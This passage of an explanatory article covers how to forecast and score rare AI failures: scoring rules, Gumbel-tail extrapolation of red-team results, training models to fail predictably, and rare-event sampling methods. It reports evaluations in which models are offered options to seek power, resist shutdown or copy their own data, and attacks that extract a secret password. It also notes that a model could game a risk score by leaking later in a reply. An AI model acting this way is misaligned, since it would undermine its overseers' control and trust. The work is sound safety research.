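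Giving extra weight to the failures has a similar effect. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If failures count 100 times as much as successes, a forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. Some weighted scores emphasise extreme outcomes and remain proper, and in the simulation they ranked the perfect forecaster first again. Selecting cases by the forecast is also safe, for example by checking every use that any forecaster gave a probability of failure above 1%.

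I think forecasters should report their honest probabilities even when a missed event would be very costly, because the forecast is separate from the decision to act on it. If a failure costs 1,000 times as much as a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1 in 1,000. CAWCR suggests that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified for fog at airports, where a missed event costs so much, but at that ratio an airport could act on an honest forecast of 1 in 500.

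### Scoring forecasts of rates

Many forecasts concern a rate over all uses, such as 20 failures per 100,000 answers. The difference between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of error for these forecasts because it ignores how large the error is relative to the true rate. The difference is 10 both when the forecast is 1 per 100,000 and the true rate is 11, and when the forecast is 100 and the true rate is 110, but the first forecast is too low by a factor of 11 and the second by only about 9%.

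*Log error* compares the logarithms of the two rates, so only their ratio matters. Williams and colleagues mostly use an equivalent measure, the symmetric multiplicative error, which divides the larger rate by the smaller. The error is 20× whether the forecast is 2 and the outcome 40 or the reverse. If either rate is zero, the error is infinite without smoothing, and with smoothing it depends on the sample size. Smoothing treats zero failures as a rate of 5 in 100,000 after 10,000 outputs, but as 5 in 10 million after a million.

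For formal tests, Williams and colleagues use the binomial negative log-likelihood, which is the log score added up over N outputs that all received the same forecast p. If K of them fail, it is

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p))

This score is proper but not symmetric. With 10 failures in 100,000 outputs, a forecast ten times too high scores 67 points worse than the correct forecast, while one ten times too low scores only 14 points worse. The penalty for being wrong by a given factor also grows with the number of failures, so common behaviours dominate an average over several behaviours.

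Whoever is guarding against disaster would probably want the opposite asymmetry. The Itakura-Saito loss provides it. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, whatever the true rate. The ratio of the true rate to the estimate, q/p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so an estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss. This is a practical problem because some methods search for inputs that cause the behaviour and return zero if they find none. Wu and Hilton dealt with it by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that fitting this adjustment requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use.

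They propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss instead:

loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The integral adds up the distance from the true rate at each point between the true rate and the estimate, multiplied by a weight that is greatest near zero. The small constant ε keeps the weight from exceeding ε^(−α), so even an estimate of zero has a finite loss. Without ε, the weight would be infinite at zero whenever α is positive, and for an α of 2 the loss for an estimate of zero would be infinite too. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α − 2) to keep the rarest or most common behaviours from dominating an average. The scaled loss depends almost entirely on the ratio between p and q.

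The parameter α sets the cost of underestimation. The table shows the effect for tenfold errors when ε is negligible.

| α | Equivalent loss | Cost of a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | squared error | 0.01 |
| 1 | binomial likelihood, for rare events | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | none of those above | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 4.8 |
| 3 | none of those above | 100 |

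Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally, about 2 for overseeing products and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. An optional further weight makes the rarest events count more.

### The best method depends on the cost of underestimation

Parulekar and Liu tested the loss on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a particular fragment of text the model's most probable output, for fragments where this happens between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. The two leading methods were their own GA-AMLS, which approaches the rare event in stages, and QLD, which recombines parts of recorded activations. The table gives their average losses.

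| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, GA-AMLS scores better than QLD on two of the three models and roughly the same on the other. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD scores much better on all three. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, while GA-AMLS's are closer to the truth on average but include some severe underestimates. At an α of 2, the penalty is about 6 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and about 992 for one 1,000 times too low, so a few severe underestimates can determine the average penalty.

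The choice of ε also matters, mainly for methods that return zeros. At the value used for the right-hand columns, the penalty for a zero is about 3,000 if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3 million if it is 1 in a million. A larger ε would make those methods look much better. The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD stayed the same over most of the range of ε values that Parulekar and Liu tried.

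### How many events a comparison needs

After release, an evaluator can compare forecasts with what happened. If one forecast of a rate is correct and a rival is wrong, the difference between their log-likelihoods measures the evidence for the correct one. Each expected failure adds a fixed amount to this evidence, on average. The table shows how much data is needed for the average evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1.

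| Rival forecast | Expected failures needed | Outputs needed at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 0.4 | 45,000 |
| Twice too high | 10 | 1 million |
| 20% too high | 170 | 17 million |
| Half the true rate | 16 | 1.6 million |
| One-tenth of the true rate | 2 | 210,000 |

These figures are averages, so a dependable test would need more data, and still more if failures cluster. Evaluators can detect a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten with fairly little data, but they will rarely have enough to choose between two forecasts that differ by 20%.

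The number of failures needed to tell forecasters apart also depends on the score. In the example with 100 failures in a million uses, the selective forecaster's lead over the base rate reaches two standard errors after about 11 failures with the log score and about 32 with the Brier score. Lerch and colleagues explain the log score's advantage with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. When one of two forecasts is true, no test can beat a comparison of their likelihoods, and the difference in their log scores is such a comparison. In their simulations, tests with the ordinary log score detected a bad forecast of extreme outcomes more often than tests with scores designed to emphasise the extremes.

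Even a large benchmark can contain too few events to measure the rarest probabilities accurately. Parulekar and Liu took their "true" probabilities from Wu and Hilton's count over 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear about four times in that sample, so its measured rate is typically off by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at an α of 1.5.

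### Fixing the forecast and the grader in advance

A comparison like this is fair only if nobody can adjust the forecast, the score or the definition of failure after seeing the results. Under Broadwater's three definitions, Gemma's failure rate is either 5,361 or 19,504 per 100,000 queries. A forecaster who predicted 5,000 and one who predicted 20,000 could each claim success by choosing the definition afterwards. Anyone comparing GA-AMLS with QLD has the same freedom in choosing α. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. When they later had to correct an input, they stopped describing the affected test as confirmatory.

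Using the same fixed grader before and after release keeps the two measurements comparable, but it can make a forecast look better than it is. The grader in the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs, flags about 101 outputs per 100,000 when the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the true rate rises tenfold after release, it flags about 109. A forecast of "no change" would then seem to be off by 8%, when it is really off by a factor of ten. Someone has to read the flagged outputs to catch this error.

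## Can near misses in testing predict the worst case in deployment?

An ordinary test records only whether each output failed. A prompt that would draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and a prompt that never would both count as passes, although one came much closer to failing. The Gumbel-tail method, which Jones and colleagues introduced in February 2025, uses these near misses. The evaluator scores each test input by how close it comes to causing the behaviour, estimates how quickly the highest scores rise as inputs get rarer, and extends that trend to the number of inputs expected in deployment.

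### Fitting a line to the near misses

The method starts with m test inputs and an elicitation probability p for each. These probabilities can span many factors of ten but can't exceed 1, so a straight line through them, or through their logarithms, would soon leave the possible range. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here and below, "log" means the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, from about −2.6 at a probability of one in a million to about 0.4 at 50%, and grows without bound as p approaches 1.

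Next, the evaluator ranks the inputs and keeps the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of all inputs and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. Write S for the share of inputs that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores,

log S = aψ + b

and they find a and b by least squares, the usual way to draw a line through scattered points. The slope a is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores.

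To forecast the score Q that one input in n exceeds, the evaluator sets S to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)), which reverses the original transformation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of inputs have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

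| One input in | Exponent x, where p = 10⁻ˣ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 | forecast |

Testing 1,000 inputs with one output each would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour here. But in a deployment of 100,000 inputs, the worst input is forecast to cause it about one time in 60.

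The published formula for Q has log n − b instead of the log n + b used above. The minus sign appears to be a slip. In this example, a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5, so the published version would put the top 1% of inputs at a probability of 99%, whereas the test measured one in a million.

Small errors in the measured points grow as the line is extended. If the top 0.1% had come out at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast for one input in 100,000 would be 0.003, and at 10⁻³·⁵ it would be 0.064. An error of about a factor of three either way in one measurement can therefore produce forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 20.

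The method also works only if there are near misses. With the invented model B, whose elicitation probabilities are all 0 or 1, a test would usually find only zeros. A probability of zero has a score of minus infinity, so there would be no line to fit.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. The largest of many quantities, suitably rescaled, tends under fairly general conditions towards one of three other shapes, and one of these is the Gumbel distribution. A quantity with that distribution exceeds x with probability

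S = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the distribution's location and β its spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε for a tiny ε. So

log S ≈ −x/β + μ/β

which is a straight line with slope −1/β. The individual scores needn't follow a Gumbel distribution themselves. Their tail is straight as long as the maximum of many scores tends towards one.

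The general theory doesn't determine which of the three shapes fits a language model. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute used. Taking the worst of n queries is a crude form of optimisation, so they suggest that the logarithm of −log p for the worst query may fall in the same way. This is only an intuition, so whether the tail is straight still has to be checked in data.

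The method deliberately discards all but ten scores. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators of this type use only the small part of a sample that is relevant to extrapolation, because typical values may carry little information about extreme ones. The drawback is that the whole forecast depends on ten numbers.

### Three kinds of risk from one line

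Worst-query risk is the simplest to forecast. It is the value of the line at one in n, which is 0.017 for 100,000 inputs in the example.

To forecast behaviour frequency, the evaluator chooses a threshold for p and uses the line to estimate what fraction of inputs exceed it. In the example, about one input in 2.6 million has a p above 10%.

With one output for each of n inputs, the aggregate risk is

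1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulation. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the ordinary ones from the test results and the rarest ones, beyond the top 1/m, from the line. If the line in the example holds throughout, the aggregate risk over 100,000 uses is about 12%, even though the forecast elicitation probability for the worst single input is only 1.7%. About nine-tenths of this risk comes from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, which a test of 1,000 inputs would barely sample.

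### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers removed queries that contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models they were fine-tuned from were to reply with a particular harmful sentence.

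To check the forecasts, they divided the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They also made forecasts with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so extrapolates from typical inputs. The table gives each method's average error in factors of ten, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

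| What the method forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. So the method was usually useful but occasionally wildly wrong, and a reader can't tell from a forecast which kind it is. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

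Larger tests improved the forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08, because additional typical inputs add little information about extreme ones.

The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated worst-query risk less often, in 34% of cases against 72% for the log-normal method, and usually by less.

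To forecast behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single key word, which is higher than that of a whole sentence. They made forecasts only where fewer than 1 in m inputs exceeded the threshold, so that a test would probably have missed the behaviour. The log-normal method did very badly because a moderate underestimate of how high the tail reaches leads to an enormous underestimate of how often inputs exceed the threshold. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over 1,000 randomly drawn test sets halved the error. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which inputs happen to be in the test set, and an evaluator with only one test set can't average it out.

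### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

One exact sentence is only a stand-in for a harmful answer, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the key word as harmful. For each substance, they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. They kept only substances for which no query in a first sample of 100 had produced harmful answers more than half the time.

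The worst-query forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test. (The main text gives the average absolute error as 0.172 and the appendix as 0.12.) When the worst query's probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. These results look much better than the earlier ones, but the task was easier because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the worst probabilities were already high enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

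Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. A test of 1,000 queries with 100 answers each requires 100,000 answers, and it still can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning a query once it looks unlikely to reach the top ten. Angell and colleagues instead estimate each query's probability by making failures artificially common and correcting for the change. They report that applying extreme value theory to these estimates accurately predicts both average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test.

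Jones and colleagues also studied a case with no attacker, where the trigger could be the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular application. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. It also wrote 107 two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or moving the model's own data elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model being tested chose that option.

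The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst system prompt had an average absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most useful when testing has not already found a system prompt that makes the misaligned answer more likely than not, and on those questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers scored each system prompt on ten questions together, the two methods were about equally accurate. The Gumbel-tail method had a clearer advantage in forecasting how many system prompts would produce a misaligned choice, with an error of 1.05 orders of magnitude against 4.10. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

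### Planning a red team's budget

Forecasts can also help a red team choose which model should write its attack queries. Suppose a fixed budget buys either many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better choice depends on how fast each model's most effective query improves as it writes more. Jones and colleagues forecast the better choice from up to 1,000 queries by each model, for 223 combinations of budget, price and test size.

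The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The gain is modest, but it takes almost no extra work if the red team has to write the first few hundred queries anyway.

### How far the line can go

All of these experiments needed deployments small enough to measure, so none extended the line by more than three factors of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 would extend it by more than six. Jones and colleagues argue that covering such a distance takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, and the errors did grow slowly with distance within the range they tested. But a tail that is straight over three factors of ten may bend over the next three, and detecting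 the bend would require data from that range.

The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. For each substance, one model following one set of instructions generated every query, and the queries varied in their details but were all broadly the same kind of attempt. Real users are much more varied, and a test may miss entire kinds of input.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed where the method's errors come from. They take the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment and split it into three parts, with a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail:

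error ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The *rank term* is noise from sampling the test set. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the one-in-1,001 level, but its true level varies from test to test and is rarer on average. The fitted line therefore tends to climb too fast, and the forecast is usually too high. With a perfectly straight tail, ten fitted scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times the size of the real one. Jones and colleagues also noticed in their red-teaming experiment that forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

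Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove this average bias by assigning slightly different levels to the ten scores, but the scatter remains. At the sizes used in one of their main experiments, even the best possible forecast of this general type would have about half the mean squared noise of the original.

The *curvature term* is the error that arises when the true tail isn't straight. If scores climb faster and faster as inputs get rarer, a line through the ten highest test scores passes below the scores of even rarer inputs, so the forecast is too low. If the climb slows, the forecast is too high. Fitting more than ten scores usually reduces the noise, but it includes less rare inputs, which can increase the error from curvature.

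The *occupancy term* matters most for unknown triggers. It arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 inputs will contain none of them about 90% of the time, whereas a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If those inputs cause the behaviour half the time, the true worst case is at least 50%. The line through the ordinary inputs in the earlier example gave 1.7%, and would give the same figure whether or not the rare kind existed.

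Schwarzer and Niekum note that a more flexible model of the tail can reduce the curvature error but has no information about a kind of input missing from the test. Correcting the forecast by its past errors doesn't solve this problem either, because the size of the forecast error depends on which rare inputs turn up, and the ordinary scores don't show that.

### Real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on real prompts labelled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

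In one example, a line was fitted to the 50 highest of 250 test scores for the smallest Qwen3 model and extended to 2,050 further prompts, which stood in for deployment. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times larger than the test set. This example was chosen for its large error. Over many random divisions of the same prompts, the typical error was a factor of about 30.

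In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most of the errors were overestimates. The reversal on WildChat may be due to the prompts, since one model wrote all of Jones and colleagues' queries for a substance to the same instructions, while many people with different aims wrote the WildChat prompts. But Schwarzer and Niekum found that the relative sizes of the error terms varied between WildChat measures, so missing kinds of input may not be the whole explanation. The evidence is also limited, because an offensive first word is a mild failure that is easy to measure, and all the WildChat prompts come from one dataset. Still, an evaluator who forecasts from real traffic should expect the forecast to be too low unless there is evidence that it isn't.

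### Training a model to fail predictably

If the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose changing the model through further training. Training produces the shape of the model's tail, so more training can make that shape easier to extrapolate.

They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. At each step, they fit the line to the test set's highest scores, compare it with the deployment set's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. When they kept the division fixed instead, the model learned to match those particular inputs, and the forecasts remained poor on new ones.

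They tried this in two artificial settings, each with a rare and dangerous kind of input that a small test usually misses. In a password game, a small language model is told never to reveal a secret word, and 0.32% of the prompts contain text that an algorithm has optimised to extract it. In a gridworld, a software agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts. "Recalibration" means adjusting the forecast by its errors on the training sets.

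| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for forecastability | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for forecastability, with recalibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | under 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk directly, with recalibration | under 6 | 26 |
| Recalibration alone | under 6 | 6 |

These factors apply to squared errors, so a factor of 60 means the error itself shrank about eightfold, and a factor of 14 means about fourfold. In the gridworld, training the agent only to perform better improved the forecast as much as training it to be forecastable, and the results differed only after recalibration.

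### Safeguards, and what they cost

A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model without a safeguard and with a fixed division of the inputs, the squared forecast error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main safeguard is an "improving-only mask", which excludes any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk score. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

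With the mask, the highest leak probability in the password game fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. This makes the forecast much less important, since nobody needs to know precisely how unlikely such a leak is. Direct risk reduction lowered the leak probability about as much but did more damage. The models with direct training answered at most nine of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the models with forecastability training answered at least 14 normally.

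The penalty on ordinary changes can also apply to the wrong word. In the first runs on WildChat, it applied to the first word the model generated, which only opened a section of hidden reasoning, and the training wrecked the models' replies. Later runs applied it to the first word of the reply, and those models still answered normally.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed a gentler version for developers who want to keep their model almost unchanged. It lets a risk score that has fallen rise again, but penalises any rise above the original level, and it stops the training from shrinking all the differences between scores. The squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on WildChat, so the error roughly halved. The forecast improved for every new password and for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. However, the penalty applies only to the training inputs, and every one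 of those 40 sets contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

### Training against the measure

Training a model to do well on a test can make the test a worse guide to what the evaluator cares about. In the password game, the risk score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password in the second word instead.

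Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. It leaked the password in 388 replies before training, including 170 where the leak came only after the first word, and in none after training. If the replies are independent, the rule of three puts the leak rate after training below about 4 in 10,000. The training also improved forecasts by five other methods that weren't used in training, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned to fit one particular line. They recommend similar checks, using measurements that play no part in training, for any model trained this way.

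No such check removes the need for examples. The training requires risk scores for a set of inputs as large as the deployment it imitates, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on new inputs of the kinds they had trained on. The password model's tail became predictable because the optimised attacks were in its training data. If a trigger is missing from both the training data and the test, it adds nothing to the error that the training reduces, and the line may fall as far below the trigger's risk score as it did before.

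## How can a probability be estimated when the event is too rare to sample?

The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from milder inputs to the worst ones, which are never observed. Physicists and engineers often change the sampling instead, so that the rare event becomes common, and then calculate how often it would have happened without the change. Since 2024, several groups have adapted these techniques to language models.

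### What direct sampling costs

If a behaviour has probability p, then n samples contain np failures on average, and chance typically moves that count by about √(np) either way. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

For a relative error of 10%, the expected number of occurrences, np, has to be 100, so the evaluator needs about 100/p samples. That is 100 million samples for a p of 10⁻⁶, and 100 billion for a p of 10⁻⁹.

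At the price Broadwater paid for short answers, 100 million samples would cost about $8,400. A large developer could afford that, but it would get only one estimate, such as the probability of one behaviour on one prompt. Repeating this for each of the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used would cost about $2.6 million.

### Importance sampling

Write P(x) for the probability of drawing a sample x in real use, and let h(x) be 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The probability we want is a sum over all possible samples:

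p = Σ P(x) h(x)

Now choose an altered distribution, Q, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

But the sum is now an average over samples drawn from Q. The evaluator can draw k samples from Q and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the sample's *weight*. If Q makes a failure 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence of it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any Q that can produce every failure P can.

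The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real use. Every weight would then equal p, so one sample would be enough to find p. But nobody can build this Q without already knowing p, so evaluators have to approximate it, and they may not be able to tell a bad approximation from a good one.

Suppose p is one in a million, and failures come in two equally common kinds. Under some Q, half of all samples are failures of the first kind, but only one in 100,000 is of the second kind. A test of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 failures, which looks like plenty of data. In 99 tests out of 100, no failure of the second kind appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining test, one appears with a weight of 0.05, and the estimate is about 50 times the true value. The estimate is therefore wrong in almost every test, even though its average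 over many tests is correct. If Q can't produce the second kind, more sampling only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. If Q produces neither kind in the test, the estimate is zero even though p is not.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two problems in a formula:

(relative error)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

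Here r is the share of samples from Q that are failures, and D measures how unevenly Q raises the probabilities of different failures. In the example, r is a half and D is about 12,500, so 1,000 samples give a relative error of 500%, nearly all of it due to D.

Weights are likely to be uneven for text because models write in short fragments called tokens, and an answer's weight is the product of the ratios of P to Q for all its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under P as under Q, the answer's weight is about 13,800.

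### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a tiny probability into larger ones. It requires a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of that score, the last of which marks the event itself, then

p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × P(reach L₃, given L₂) × …

The evaluator draws 1,000 samples, scores them, and sets L₁ so that the best 100 pass. They discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the survivors. Then they change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below L₁. If this works well, the evaluator has 1,000 varied samples that behave like fresh draws from the part of the distribution above L₁. They then set L₂ so that the best 100 of these pass, and repeat the process.

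An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 given the previous stage. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the squared relative error of each stage is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The total over six stages is 0.054, and its square root gives a relative error of about 23% from 6,000 samples. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million samples for the same accuracy.

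That is the ideal case. In practice, copies resemble the survivors they came from, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent samples. If all the survivors of an early stage are of one kind, the later stages may never reach a different kind of failure.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Evaluators can use either technique to estimate the chance that a random prompt makes the model fail (the question for the invented model B) or the chance that one fixed prompt gets a harmful answer (the question for model A).

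### Estimating the probability of rare inputs

Wu and Hilton started this line of work on language models in 2024 with a problem simple enough to check. They drew the tokens of each input independently at random from one of eight artificial distributions. The event was that the model ranked a particular token as the most probable next one, which stood in for a harmful behaviour.

Importance-sampling methods search for inputs that bring the model closer to producing the target token, then reweight the results. Another approach runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its final activations, and extrapolates to activations that would produce the target. One such method, QLD, splits each recorded activation into a part that bears on the target and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 recordings yield a million combinations. This treats the two parts as independent,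 which they may not be.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both were more accurate than direct sampling, but they compared the estimates after adjusting them to fit the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) scores the raw estimates instead. In these, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets, and QLD, an extrapolation method, overestimates those targets the most.

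The same paper introduces GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to the recorded activations and draw new ones from it. Their score is the value the model assigns to the target token minus the highest value it assigns to any other token. This score is negative for ordinary activations and reaches zero at the event, so it can track how close an activation is to the event. At each stage, the method changes the surviving activations in small random steps while keeping them close to typical ones.

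GA-AMLS requires access to the model's activations and final layer. Tests on Wu and Hilton's small models checked its estimates for probabilities as low as one in a billion. Direct counting took billions of runs for each input distribution, whereas GA-AMLS works from stored activations, though it is slower than QLD.

Parulekar and Liu traced GA-AMLS's severe underestimates to a poor match between the fitted distribution and the real tail of the activations, so longer runs wouldn't fix them. In tuning, replacing the fitted distribution's heavy tails with those of a bell curve typically made the loss about five times worse. GA-AMLS can also count activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety guarantee.

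#### Treating the model as a black box

RARETRAP, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, needs only prompts and responses. It uses a second, openly available model to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers change the prompt, so the method can use splitting even though text doesn't vary smoothly.

One of its scores is the length of the response. With OLMo-3-7B, about one random prompt in ten produced at least 479 tokens, and one in 100 produced at least 992. Of the prompts in that top 1%, about 38.5% produced 20,000 tokens or more, so moderately long responses helped predict runaway ones. The estimated probability that a random prompt produces at least 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%.

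Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using 3,700 calls, they estimated that Sonnet at its high reasoning setting had a 3.35 in 10,000 chance of reaching 20,000 tokens. Under ideal conditions, the relative error of this estimate would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 calls to match that accuracy. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

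They checked four configurations against direct sampling, with five runs of each. The average estimates all fell within the direct samples' 95% intervals. But they claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities in those checks, and their smallest estimates are around one in 10,000. In 16 of the 40 open-model cases, the behaviour wasn't rare on these prompts. At least 10% of the first 200 prompts triggered it, so splitting was unnecessary.

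These are still rates for artificial prompts. The procedure doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and Sonnet's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter. The estimates also depend on which model is used to generate the prompts. For runaway length in Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's.

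### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

When the prompt is fixed, only the model's answer is random. Two of the four recent methods sample from an altered copy of the model, and the other two use only the original.

#### Sampling from an altered copy

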